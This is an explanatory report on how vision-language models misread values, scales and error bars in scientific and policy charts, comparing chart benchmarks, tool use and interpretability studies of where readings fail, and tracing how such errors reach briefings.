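# Risks of AI models summarizing scientific and policy figures for decision makers

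## How a figure is read and how a wrong reading reaches a decision maker

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe figures (the charts, plots and graphs in papers and reports) in words. An official, a reviewer of scientific literature or another AI system can then work from the description without opening the figure. The danger is a misreading, which is a statement that gets a figure's values, trend, units or range of uncertainty wrong.

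In many fields the figure is the main source of the numbers. An oncologist compares treatments on survival curves, and a structural engineer takes the design wind speed for a building from a contour map. Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026), who built the *Chartography* test from professional charts, note that such charts typically do not print the values these decisions need. A human reader or a model has to estimate them from the position of a line or a point.

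### From pixels to a number

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) analyzes models with three components. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, an adapter converts those lists into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. A reading can fail at any of these stages. The encoder may miss a mark, the mark's position may be lost in the handoff to the language model, or the language model may reason badly from a position it received correctly. A model with tools can also crop and enlarge the image and run code on it before answering, which lets it measure positions in pixels instead of estimating them.

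Every figure has an encoding, a rule that turns numbers into position, length, color or area. Reading a value means running that rule backward, and for a single value in an ordinary scientific figure this takes about six steps:

1. Find the right panel. Scientific figures often hold several, with similar axes and colors.
2. Match the legend to the mark, so that the blue line is the treated group and not the control.
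3. Locate the mark. For a stacked bar this means both ends of the segment, since its top alone gives a running total.
4. Find the ticks on either side of the mark, on the axis that belongs to that series.
5. Interpolate: judge how far the mark lies between the two ticks and convert that distance into a number.
6. Apply the unit and the scale, such as "in thousands" or "percent".

The way to estimate a value between two ticks depends on the type of axis. If a mark lies a fraction f of the way from tick a to tick b, its value on a linear axis is a + f(b − a). On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, its value is a × (b/a)^f. For a point midway between the gridlines for 1 and 100 on a logarithmic axis, f is 0.5 and the correct value is 1 × 100^0.5 = 10. Applying the linear rule by mistake gives 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5, which is about five times the correct value but does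 not look wrong.

Models usually make a less extreme version of this mistake. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on figures from biology preprints and found that they generally recognize a logarithmic axis but make errors when they convert a position between two ticks into a value. One answer was 300 where the true value was 252.59. That is an error of about 7.5% of the distance between two powers of ten on the axis, but it makes the number 19% too high. Models also tend to choose values printed on the axis. When a bar at 4.99 visibly extended past the last labeled tick, which was 4, eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4.

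The same pattern appears with gauges and measuring cylinders. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), models usually identified the instrument, the unit and the spacing of the main ticks, then misread the needle's position by one small tick. Recognizing a type of chart and reading a value from a point on it seem to be separate skills, and the models are much better at the first.

### What the bars around a value mean

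Many figures also show an uncertainty interval around each value, such as an error bar, a confidence band or a forecast fan. A model can read every position correctly and still misread the figure, because bars that look identical can represent different quantities.

Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, imagines a study of fasting blood sugar in 36 randomly chosen people from the Iranian city of Shiraz. The mean is 106 mg/dL and the standard deviation is 30. The standard deviation describes how much individuals vary. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 95% of people lie within two standard deviations of the mean, here between 46 and 166. The standard error describes how precisely the sample estimates the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, so 30/√36 = 5. The 95% confidence interval is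 roughly the mean plus or minus two standard errors, here 96 to 116. With very small samples the multiplier is larger, about four for three observations. Strictly, "95%" means that if researchers drew many samples and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

So each arm of the error bar on this result could be 30, 10 or 5 units long, and readers can tell which convention the author chose only from the caption. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that some people mistake standard error bars for the variability of the data. A model that made this mistake here would report that most people fall between 101 and 111, when about two thirds fall between 76 and 136.

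### Kinds of misreading

Several papers classify the errors that models make. *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) classifies errors in captions by early systems such as GPT-4V. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (Duan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 309 wrong answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 39 types of chart error for a test of software that converts documents into text and tables. The lists overlap but group the errors differently. Seven kinds of error cover most of what matters to someone relying on a model's output.

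| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Example from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | The number does not match the mark | Every bar comes out one gridline too high | Doulcet and colleagues |
| Axis or unit | The reader uses the wrong axis or states the wrong unit | A series on the right-hand axis, read against the left one, is off by a factor of four | Doulcet and colleagues |
| Scale | The wrong rule converts position into number | A nonlinear scale treated as linear | Garre and colleagues |
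| Legend | The value goes to the wrong series or category | A map color for 6–8% matched to the band for 4–6% | Duan and colleagues |
| Trend | The direction or steepness is wrong | Falling voter turnout described as rising | Huang and colleagues |
| Interval | The uncertainty is missing, wrong or of the wrong type | Standard error taken for the spread of the data | *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* |
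| Invented element | The statement concerns something the figure does not contain | An extra series with plausible values | Doulcet and colleagues |

The interval row has no counterpart in the lists of chart errors by Huang and colleagues or Doulcet and colleagues, because neither list includes error bars. This is a real gap, since much scientific and policy argument depends on them. Doulcet and colleagues even count a model's answer of 410–415 for a true value of 412.5 as a minor error, though they say a cautious reader of an unlabeled chart would answer this way.

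Their ranking of errors by severity is more useful, though they say it rests on judgment rather than measurement. They rate an error as critical if it can mislead a reader and major if it leaves a visible gap. A missing data series is therefore major because a reader may notice the gap, while an invented one is critical because a reader has no reason to doubt it.

### From figure to briefing

A misread value causes harm later, after it has passed through several steps. A model describes the figure in a sentence, a person or another model includes that sentence in a summary, and the summary is then used in a briefing, a literature review or another AI analysis.

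Suppose a report shows the earlier blood sugar result as a bar at 106 with an error bar from 96 to 116. A model writes that mean fasting blood sugar was 106 mg/dL, with a 95% confidence interval of 96 to 116, in a sample of 36 people. The sentence is accurate, but without the figure, readers can't check the number at a glance. A summary shortens this to "average fasting blood sugar in the city is 106", which omits the interval. The briefing then warns that the average resident is above 100, a common threshold for prediabetes, and leaves out the study's conditions, including the small sample. Because the interval included values below 100, the study did not establish whether the true mean lies above 100. Nobody misread anything at any of these steps. If the model had read 116 at the start, the error would have carried through to every later sentence, and no one with only the text could have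 found it.

Turning a table into a figure loses some precision before any model reads it. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5, working as an agent with image and code tools, the same 500 questions with either the figures or the source tables. It answered 90.0% correctly from the figures and 97.4% from the tables. They warn that small reading errors can "silently propagate" into later analysis.

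How much a misreading distorts later work depends on how that work uses it. In data extraction, researchers recover numbers from published figures for reuse, for instance in a meta-analysis, which pools many studies and commonly weights each by one over its squared standard error. Someone who mistakes the blood sugar study's standard error of 5 for a standard deviation will divide it by √36 a second time, get 0.83, and give the study 36 times its proper weight.

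Some direct evidence shows that models drop hedges and intervals, though it comes from text rather than figures. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with the instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Of 26 marked pieces of information, 8.8 survived on average. Names and places tended to survive, while percentages, vote counts, quotations and hedges were lost quickly. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost information. No ministry relays a document through 100 models, and the instruction invited selection, but most of the loss came within the first 20 steps. The lost details are the ones a reader needs to judge how far to trust a claim. In medicine, *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests how often a model turns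 a hedged diagnosis into a certain one when it summarizes or simplifies clinical text.

Conditions can be lost even earlier if a model sees only a paper's abstract. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had the model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the eight journals, the discussion made the weakest claim. A model that sees only the abstract would start from a more confident version of the finding. It is reasonable to infer that its summaries would be overconfident, but Thelwall did not test any summaries.

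### Why a wrong number in fluent text is hard to notice

A misplaced decimal point is easier to notice in a bar chart than in a sentence. If someone plots 412.5 as 41.25, the bar shrinks to a tenth of its height, and anyone who expected the bars to be similar will stop and look. A reader of the sentence "revenue in the region was 41.25 million" has no neighboring values to compare, and can object only if they already know roughly what the number should be.

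Good prose makes a wrong reading more convincing, because people tend to treat text that is easy to process as more likely to be true. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that polish used to be some evidence of care, because it took education and editing to produce, and that language models now produce it with almost no human effort. In the relay experiments by Ghafouri and Ferrara, human readers rated the text that had passed through the chain as more credible and more polished than the original, yet recalled fewer facts from it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's written reasoning and found that participants who missed an error trusted the model about as much as they did when there was none. Omissions were the easiest errors to miss. People both missed the error and relied heavily on the answer in 27.5% of trials with omissions, compared with 14.5% of trials with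 contradictions. Leaving a confidence interval out of a summary is also an omission. None of this work tested misread charts, so it applies to them only by analogy, but the analogy looks close.

The errors that more capable models still make may be harder to spot. Garre and colleagues describe a frequent failure in which the model picks the correct curve, formula and procedure but misreads one input, so its result is wrong even though nearly all of its reasoning is sound. Huang and colleagues saw an early form of this in 2023. Small specialized models wrote obvious nonsense, but people noticed the large general models' errors only when they compared the data points with the axes.

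### What each kind of evidence can establish

Benchmarks test many models on questions with known answers and count an answer as correct if it falls within a tolerance, the permitted distance from the reference value. They are the best source for how often a given model errs on a given set of figures, but scores depend heavily on which figures are chosen. Garre and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, while Zhang and colleagues favored large, uncrowded marks. GPT-5.6 Sol, at default settings and without tools, scored 39.5% on Garre's benchmark in July 2026 and 87.5% on Zhang's that autumn. Neither score shows how often the model would misread figures in policy reports. A model can also reach a correct answer through a wrong reading. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro made two mistakes on a measuring cylinder that canceled out.

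Studies of model internals can locate where a reading fails, which no score can do. Because they need access to those internals, they tend to use small open models. Tartaglini and colleagues used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

Controlled experiments change only one feature of a figure at a time, so they can show which features cause misreadings. They are also the natural way to look for directional error, a misreading that tends to favor the expected or desired conclusion. A researcher can redraw a chart with altered data, called a counterfactual chart, and check whether the model reports the new values or the expected ones. An effect found this way may still be rare in ordinary use.

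Studies that compare AI summaries with their source papers, or measure the accuracy of data extraction, are closer to real work. But a wrong number in a summary may have come from the text, a table or a figure, and often nobody can tell which. Case reports from governments show that errors reach official documents, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because there is no count of the documents without errors. Only experiments on human readers directly test whether people catch a misreading in what they read.

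## Benchmark tests of reading values from charts

### How a chart benchmark works

Researchers build a chart benchmark by collecting images, writing questions about them and recording a reference answer to each. CharXiv, a widely used benchmark of charts from research preprints, is typical. Mercor, a company that tests AI models and sells training data, asks a model each of 5,000 CharXiv questions three times and averages the runs. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, the model answers in a single step at its highest reasoning effort, the setting that allows the most written reasoning before an answer. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, grades the answers.

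Grading is easy when the answer is an axis label. But a number estimated from an unlabeled curve will almost never match the reference value exactly, so the test needs a tolerance. A reading r usually counts as correct if it is within a fixed percentage t, commonly 5%, of the reference value v, so that |r − v| ≤ t × |v|.

A 5% tolerance suits charts badly because the error it allows grows with the correct value. On an axis that runs from 0 to 100 over 500 pixels, each pixel represents 0.2 units. For a bar at 90, the tolerance allows an error of 4.5 units, or about 22 pixels, which is easy to see. For a bar at 2, it allows 0.1 units, or half a pixel, which almost nobody could judge by eye. If the correct answer is the year 2020, any year from 1919 to 2121 is accepted.

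In Chartography, the test of professional charts by Garre and colleagues, experts instead set an acceptable range for each chart. Surge AI, the data company that publishes the test, gives the example of a contour map of wind speeds where the answer is near 150 mph and experts accept 140 to 150. A 5% tolerance around 150 would reject a reading of 141 and accept one of 157. On a growth chart, the height of a typical four-year-old girl is 100.5 cm and the experts accept 100 to 101, so a 5% tolerance would be ten times too wide.

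Under either rule, an answer just outside the range counts the same as one that is wrong by a factor of ten. The score also gives almost no information about whether wrong answers tend to be too high or too low, which can only be found by checking the individual answers.

### CharXiv and ChartMuseum

Researchers at Princeton University released CharXiv in June 2024 with 2,323 charts. Its descriptive questions ask about basic elements such as axis labels, and its reasoning questions require combining several elements of a chart. Four of every five public questions are descriptive. In the Princeton team's tests, people correctly answered 92.1% of the descriptive questions and 80.5% of the reasoning questions, or about 90% of the whole set.

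The best models are now above that. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page for November 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 96.4%, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 96.1%, and GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.0%. With 5,000 questions, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about half a percentage point, so these four are roughly tied. The scores are also a weaker measure of reading values than they seem, because a model can answer many of the descriptive questions by reading printed text.

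*ChartMuseum* (2025), from a team that includes researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, has 1,162 expert-written questions about real charts from 184 sources. Some questions need almost only the chart's text, some are easiest to answer from its visual features, and others fall in between or need both. People answered 93% of all questions correctly and 98.2% of the visual ones.

Models did much better on questions they could answer from a chart's text than on questions that required visual reasoning. On the ChartMuseum leaderboard, whose results are mostly from 2025, GPT-5-mini had the highest overall score, at 63.3%. It answered 89.4% of the text questions correctly but only 52.6% of the visual ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82.1% on text questions and 41.0% on visual ones. The ChartMuseum researchers also built a synthetic set of charts that could only be solved visually, and found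 that models got much worse as the charts became more complex, while people did not. So in 2025 a model's overall score depended a great deal on how many of the answers were printed on the chart.

That gap has since narrowed. When Surge AI launched Chartography in the summer of 2026, it reported that several models exceeded 80% on ChartMuseum and that leading models scored about 90% on CharXiv. It also said many of the remaining misses seemed to come from wrong reference answers. Surge had a reason to say the older tests were no longer useful, since it was introducing a competing one, but the scores support that claim. Once errors in a benchmark are about as common as the models' errors, a higher score no longer shows better chart reading.

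### A held-out version of CharXiv

Anyone can download CharXiv's public questions, so they may end up in a model's training data. Such contamination lets a model score well partly by remembering answers. One check is to write new questions and keep them private. Mercor had experts write 150 for a version called CharXiv Extended, and every model with a published score on both sets does worse on the new one. Mercor reports that GPT-5.5 falls from 94.6% to 82.7%, GPT-5.4 from 93.4% to 82.7%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max from 94.1% to 82.9%.

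The 12-point drop for GPT-5.5 combines the benefit of having seen the old questions with any extra difficulty of the new ones, so it does not measure how much of the score came from memory. Mercor's other extended benchmarks suggest that it does not match the difficulty of its new questions to that of the old ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Claude Opus 5 scores 52.0% on the old questions and 61.0% on the new ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra scores 44.9% and 70.7%. Contamination cannot explain a rise, so those new questions must be easier. The new chart questions could just as well be harder, for example because they include a larger share of reasoning questions. *Benchmarking methodology* does not describe how the experts wrote them.

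The drops are also similar across developers. Among the nine models with scores for both sets on Mercor's pages, they range from 8.2 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 to 11.9 for GPT-5.5. The spread would probably be wider if one company had trained heavily on CharXiv and another had not. This suggests that harder questions caused the drops, but the evidence is not conclusive because all of the companies may have trained on the public set.

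Contamination can also raise scores on private questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model on near-copies of some of a benchmark's questions also raised its scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark. The tests were not about charts, but a model that had practiced on CharXiv would probably also do somewhat better on new questions in the same style, so even the lower score would slightly overstate how well it reads charts.

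Harder questions probably explain much of the drop, but confirming this would require a human score on both sets.

The 150 questions are also too few to distinguish between close scores. Each score has a margin of error of about six points, and if Mercor also ran each of these questions three times, the gap between 82.7% and 82.9% is one answer out of 450.

### Chartography

Chartography has only 100 tasks, but they are much closer to professional work. Clinicians, engineers, scientists and financial professionals wrote them about the kinds of charts they use at work, such as survival curves, wind roses, contour maps and engineering design charts. Each task's writer also supplied an answer, the acceptable range, and a walkthrough of every visual and computational step, and other experts checked all three.

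Surge AI argues that older benchmarks are easy because they mostly use bar, line, pie and scatter charts, with questions that take one or two steps. A Chartography task can require a model to find the right curve, estimate a point between gridlines, read another value elsewhere and apply a professional convention before it does any arithmetic. In one task, the model gets a pipe's diameter and flow and has to use a design chart to find the minimum width of a riprap apron, a bed of stones that prevents erosion where the pipe discharges water. The answer is 30 feet, and the experts accept 29 to 31.

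Surge groups the failures into five types:

- **Missed elements.** One task used a Sankey diagram, which shows flows as bands of varying width. Every model found the largest flow into a sector and missed the three thinner ones beside it.
- **Wrong value from the right feature.** Models followed the correct curve but read its peak two gridlines too low, or assigned a place on a map to the neighboring contour band.
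- **Three-dimensional geometry.** On surface plots, no model used the projected gridlines that people rely on to read them.
- **Broken conventions.** In a riprap task the flow was below the range of the curve. Engineers use the curve's lowest plotted value in that case, but most models extended the curve past its end, and one invented a formula.
- **Compounding errors.** Several models added to the damage from a single misread input by rounding every intermediate value, even when the question asked for precision.

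The broken conventions are a different kind of problem. A model could measure every position on the riprap chart perfectly and still give an unsafe answer, because the rule it needs is not printed on the chart.

In August 2026 the best score without tools was 45%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November, the top scores on the leaderboard of Garre and colleagues were 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only four of the 42 models listed score above 50%, and the median is about 25%, so someone using a cheaper or older model should expect a score well below the best.

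Some of the rise may not reflect better chart reading. Surge published all the tasks, so newer models may have trained on them. The tasks were also chosen from ones that a leading model had failed, which put the models used for that selection at a disadvantage that later models do not share. Still, models from three companies beat the August record by at least 20 points. GPT-6 Luna, a small model from the newest OpenAI generation, scored 29.1%, slightly below its predecessor's 31.4%. If leaked answers were the main cause of the rise, Luna should probably have gained as well, although small models memorize less.

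The same models score very differently on the three tests. The scores below come from Mercor and from Garre and colleagues. No model used tools, and some models' reasoning settings differed slightly between tests.

| Model | CharXiv, public | CharXiv, held-out | Chartography |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% | 29.1% |
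| Muse Spark 1.1 | 95.2% | 86.4% | 24.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.3% | 87.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.8% | 85.1% | 71.0% |

These models score within four points of each other on public CharXiv but differ by up to 47 points on Chartography. Muse Spark 1.1 scores slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on the held-out questions but about a third as high on Chartography. A good result on ordinary scientific charts is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on specialized ones.

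Surge and Mercor both sell data to AI developers, and they have a reason to write hard tests and stress the low scores because failures help them sell data that might fix the problem. The scores may still be accurate, and others can rerun Chartography because its tasks and grading scripts are public. Anthropic has rerun it on its own models, and its results are within four points of Surge's for all four models that both have tested. Nobody outside Mercor can check the held-out CharXiv questions this way.

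### The effect of tools

Letting a model work on the image produces the largest improvement on Chartography. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic compares three models with and without tools. The tools were a cropping function and a container, an isolated computer environment where the model could run code on the image file. Anthropic ran every model at maximum effort and averaged five runs.

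| Model | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

Tools removed about three quarters of each model's errors and narrowed the gap between the models from 13 points to about 3. The newer model's advantage was mostly in reading values by eye, which matters less once a model can enlarge the chart and measure it.

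More reasoning does not have the same effect. Surge AI found that some models wrote far more text without reading charts any better, and that models often carried an early misreading through long reasoning instead of correcting it. Anthropic found that letting its models crop and analyze images could be much more cost-effective than having them think for longer. These results make sense if the error happens when the model looks at the image, because any further reasoning would then rely on the wrong number.

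Scores reached 86% with tools, so unless the models had memorized answers, at most about one task in seven can have a wrong reference answer or an unreadable chart.

Newer models do much better without tools. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, reports 73.4% for that model, 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra. With only 100 tasks, these three are effectively tied. All three are still about ten points below Claude Opus 5 with tools, though Opus 5 scored under 30% without them. The ability to run code on a figure has therefore mattered more than the choice among these models.

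Tools seem to help only with tasks where the model has to measure something. On GDP.pdf, another Surge test, models answer questions about professional documents such as dosage tables and quarterly filings. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of the grading criteria without tools and 85.1% with them.

### From a score to a report

A report usually contains many numbers, and readers need all the important ones to be right. If a model reads each value correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that n readings are all correct is pⁿ. GPT-5.6 Sol scores roughly 92% on public CharXiv. At that accuracy, the probability that 20 readings are all correct is 0.92²⁰, or 0.19. About four in five reports with 20 readings would therefore contain at least one error, and the average would be 1.6 errors per report.

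| Accuracy | Where it comes from | All 20 correct | Expected errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98.2% | People, ChartMuseum visual questions | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 96.4% | Claude Opus 5.5, public CharXiv, no tools | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| 93% | People, all ChartMuseum questions | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| 86.2% | Claude Fable 5.1, Chartography, with tools | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| 82.7% | GPT-5.5, held-out CharXiv, no tools | 0.02 | 3.5 |
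| 73.4% | Claude Fable 5.2, Chartography, no tools | 0.002 | 5.3 |

People also misread charts. Someone who reads charts at the overall human accuracy on ChartMuseum would get all 20 values right less than a quarter of the time, so matching human accuracy is not enough for a long report that nobody checks. A reader would need about 99.7% accuracy on each value to have a 95% chance of getting all 20 right.

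The calculation is rough, mainly because errors are not independent. A model that picks the wrong axis will probably get every value in that figure wrong. Suppose the 20 readings consist of five from each of four figures, and the model gets each figure either entirely right or entirely wrong. At 92% accuracy, the chance of a report without errors rises from 0.19 to 0.72 (0.92⁴). The expected number of errors is still 1.6, but they now occur in groups of five. Values that are all wrong in the same way may also look more consistent, and so more convincing, than a single wrong value.

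The table also treats each benchmark question as one reading, although many questions require several. If a Chartography task took three readings and nothing else could go wrong, a score of 73.4% would correspond to about 90% accuracy on each reading. The bottom rows are therefore too pessimistic for simple values. The CharXiv rows may be too optimistic, because many CharXiv questions do not ask for a value.

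### Why benchmark figures are not a sample of briefing figures

None of these benchmarks uses a random sample of figures from government briefings, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a model misreads such figures. CharXiv uses charts from research preprints, ChartMuseum uses charts chosen for variety, and Chartography uses charts chosen for specialization and difficulty.

A model's accuracy depends heavily on the mix of figures it reads. Suppose a tenth of the readings in a briefing are as hard as Chartography tasks and the rest are as easy as public CharXiv questions. Averaging each model's scores on the two benchmarks with those weights gives an accuracy of 93% for GPT-6 Astra without tools and 89% for Muse Spark 1.2. If half the readings are as hard as Chartography tasks, the accuracies fall to 83% and 64%. The two models would therefore perform similarly in an office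 that mostly uses simple bar charts, but GPT-6 Astra would be much more accurate in one that works with flood maps and engineering curves.

Benchmarks also make the task easier than it is in office use. Each question comes with the right image and specifies what to look for. An official is more likely to upload a long PDF and ask for the main points, so the model has to find the figures and decide which values matter. It can leave out an important figure without giving a wrong answer, and a benchmark of separate questions would not detect that.

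Document format can also affect scores. OfficeQA, a test by the company Databricks, consists of questions about historical US Treasury bulletins and concerns tables more than charts. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 69.0% on the harder part of the test when given text already extracted from the documents. Anthropic notes that Databricks measured 57.9% for the earlier Claude Fable 5 when it read the documents as images. The models differ, so the gap is not purely an effect of format, but Anthropic says that all models score substantially lower when working from the raw PDFs.

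## Studies of where in the model the reading goes wrong

Errors can arise in the vision encoder, in the transfer to the language model or in the reasoning that follows, and each kind needs a different remedy. For example, longer reasoning can't restore information about position that never reached the language model.

*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) describes the most common design, in which the encoder produces one list of numbers for each small square of the image and the language model receives these lists in one sequence with the words of the question. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) tested the small open model InternVL3.5-8B on bar charts, and each list that reached the language model covered 28 by 28 pixels. On an axis that runs from 0 to 60 over 350 pixels, 28 pixels span almost 5 units, so the list also has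 to record where inside the square a bar ends.

### The FUGU study

Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford University built a test called FUGU (Fundamentals of Graph Understanding) from 768 plain scatter plots with 1 to 16 points each. Every point has its own combination of shape and color and sits at whole-number coordinates, so the model doesn't have to estimate values between ticks. The 3,968 questions ask a model to count the points, give a point's coordinates, find the distance between two points, pick the highest or lowest, or calculate the average position.

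The three models still did poorly. InternVL3 14B answered 69.3% correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 7B 55.7% and LLaMA-3.2 11B 55%. All three always counted a single point correctly and never counted 16 points correctly.

The researchers used linear probes to test whether the encoders had recorded the positions. A linear probe predicts a value, here a point's coordinates, from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model. Researchers fit the weights on images where they know the coordinates, then test the probe on new images. If the predictions are accurate, the information is present in an easily usable form. The probes recovered the coordinates from all three encoders with 100% accuracy, even for plots where the model's own answer was wrong.

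Probes were less accurate inside the language models than in the encoders. In LLaVA-OneVision their accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover, and in LLaMA-3.2 it rose from layer to layer but never reached the encoder's level. In InternVL3, the best of the three at reporting coordinates, it stayed fairly high throughout. This suggests that the main weakness is the transfer from encoder to language model, at least in the two weaker models.

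A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also used activation patching. They ran a model on two nearly identical plots, copied the internal numbers for the squares containing a point from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match the plot the numbers came from. If it did, the answer depended on those numbers. Copying only the numbers for those squares always worked at the start of the encoder, where it amounts to pasting the point into the picture. It worked less often in deeper layers, because the encoder had spread the information across other squares.

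The researchers then wrote the correct coordinates into the model's reasoning. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially with these inputs, which means much of their arithmetic was sound. When the models listed the coordinates themselves, the lists helped little or made their answers worse. LLaMA-3.2's lists were 91% accurate for the simplest plots but only about 20% for crowded ones.

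On plots of 16 to 128 points, correct coordinates made all three models worse at answering questions about correlations, clusters, outliers or the shape of a curve. Turning a figure into a table may therefore help a model get values right but make it worse at judging patterns.

Fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) also fell short. After up to 100,000 examples covering both sets of tasks, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.7% for LLaMA-3.2, from 59.4% to 77.9% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 67.1% to 85.9% for InternVL3. Tartaglini and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in how such models are built. That conclusion seems too strong for InternVL3, which gave positions correctly 99.2% of the time after training. Its remaining errors were mostly about overall patterns.

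### Later evidence on the transfer and the reasoning

In *ChartProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) trained three small open models on simple questions about bar charts, such as which bar is tallest, and left the vision encoders unchanged. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on these questions rose from 36.8% to 85.9%, so its encoder must already have supplied most of the information it needed. Its score on complex questions, which were not part of the training, rose from 24.0 to 36.7 out of 100, so some apparent reasoning errors were reading errors. Part of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format, since LLaVA-1.6 started at 0.3% on the simple questions, which is worse than guessing.

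A model can also read a chart correctly and calculate correctly as separate steps, but fail when it has to do both at once. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on each chart question in three ways: extracting the values, calculating from the correct values without the image, and answering directly. In 40.2% to 75.6% of the wrong direct answers, the same model had done both separate steps correctly. Feeding a model's own extracted values into a second call raised accuracy by 11.6 to 25.0 points. These results are for template questions, but on questions written by people, such failures made up only 23.0% of wrong direct answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 13.3% for Molmo2-O-7B.

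Niu and colleagues studied successful readings, in InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They changed a bar's height by one tick, then copied internal numbers from the original chart into the run on the altered one. They measured the effect as

R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered),

where M is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered chart's answer. R is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original preference. Copying the area around the bar's top gave an R of 0.94 for InternVL and 0.78 for Qwen. The unchanged body of the bar gave 0.49 and 0.33, though it covered about twice as many squares. Both models seem to get a bar's height mainly from its top edge, as a person would.

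They also combined information from different charts. Suppose a bar shows 20 and the ticks are 5 apart. Making the bar one tick taller gives 25, doubling the axis values gives 40, and doing both gives 50. The researchers copied the taller bar from one run and the doubled axis from another into a run on the original chart. InternVL then ranked the combined answer (50 in this example) highest of the four in 99.6% of cases, and Qwen did in 90.8%, although none of the three charts showed that value.

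Both models had more trouble reading the axis scale than the height. When only the height changed, they read both the original and the altered chart correctly in about 95% of pairs. When the axis scale changed, the share fell to 85.0% for InternVL and 72.0% for Qwen.

### Errors in the models' explanations

Researchers can't look inside most commercial models, but they can study the explanations these models write. Four models each answered 53 questions from a standard graph test, redrawn with new data, five times, with the answer options in a different order each time. Duan and colleagues classified 309 wrong answers from these 1,060 trials, using eleven codes in four groups.

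| Group | Codes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Misunderstands the task; misaligns ambiguous terms | Calculates a difference when the question asks for a range |
| Visual perception | Misinterprets color; misreads values; focuses on the wrong place | Reports 40 for a mark at 50 |
| Visual reasoning | Wrong comparison; wrong logic; conclusion contradicts the values; incomplete logic | Reads A as 79 and B as 60, then concludes that A is smaller |
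| Coherence | Contradicts itself; changes its answer with the order of options | Explains that A is greater, then answers B |

Duan and colleagues break down errors in detail only for Claude Sonnet 4. Its errors on stacked bar and pie charts, where a reader has to match colors and judge sizes at the same time, were mainly misread values. Its errors on line and area charts were spread more evenly across reasoning and coherence.

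Qwen3-VL made 36 errors, Claude Sonnet 4 made 67, Gemini 2.5 made 71 and GPT-5 made 135. GPT-5 gave every position correctly on FUGU, so its high count here may partly reflect the prompt or answer format. The codes also depend on explanations of at most five sentences, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. Even after Wang and colleagues trained models to write down the chart values before answering, 2.7% to 6.3% of the correct answers came with a wrong value.

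### Do models fail where people fail?

Someone checking an AI summary will probably start with the figures that look difficult, which works only if those are also the figures models misread. According to Duan and colleagues, both people and models misunderstand questions and misread values, but only models make the reasoning and coherence errors. A checker who sees that a summary quotes 79 and 60 correctly may not check which one it describes as smaller.

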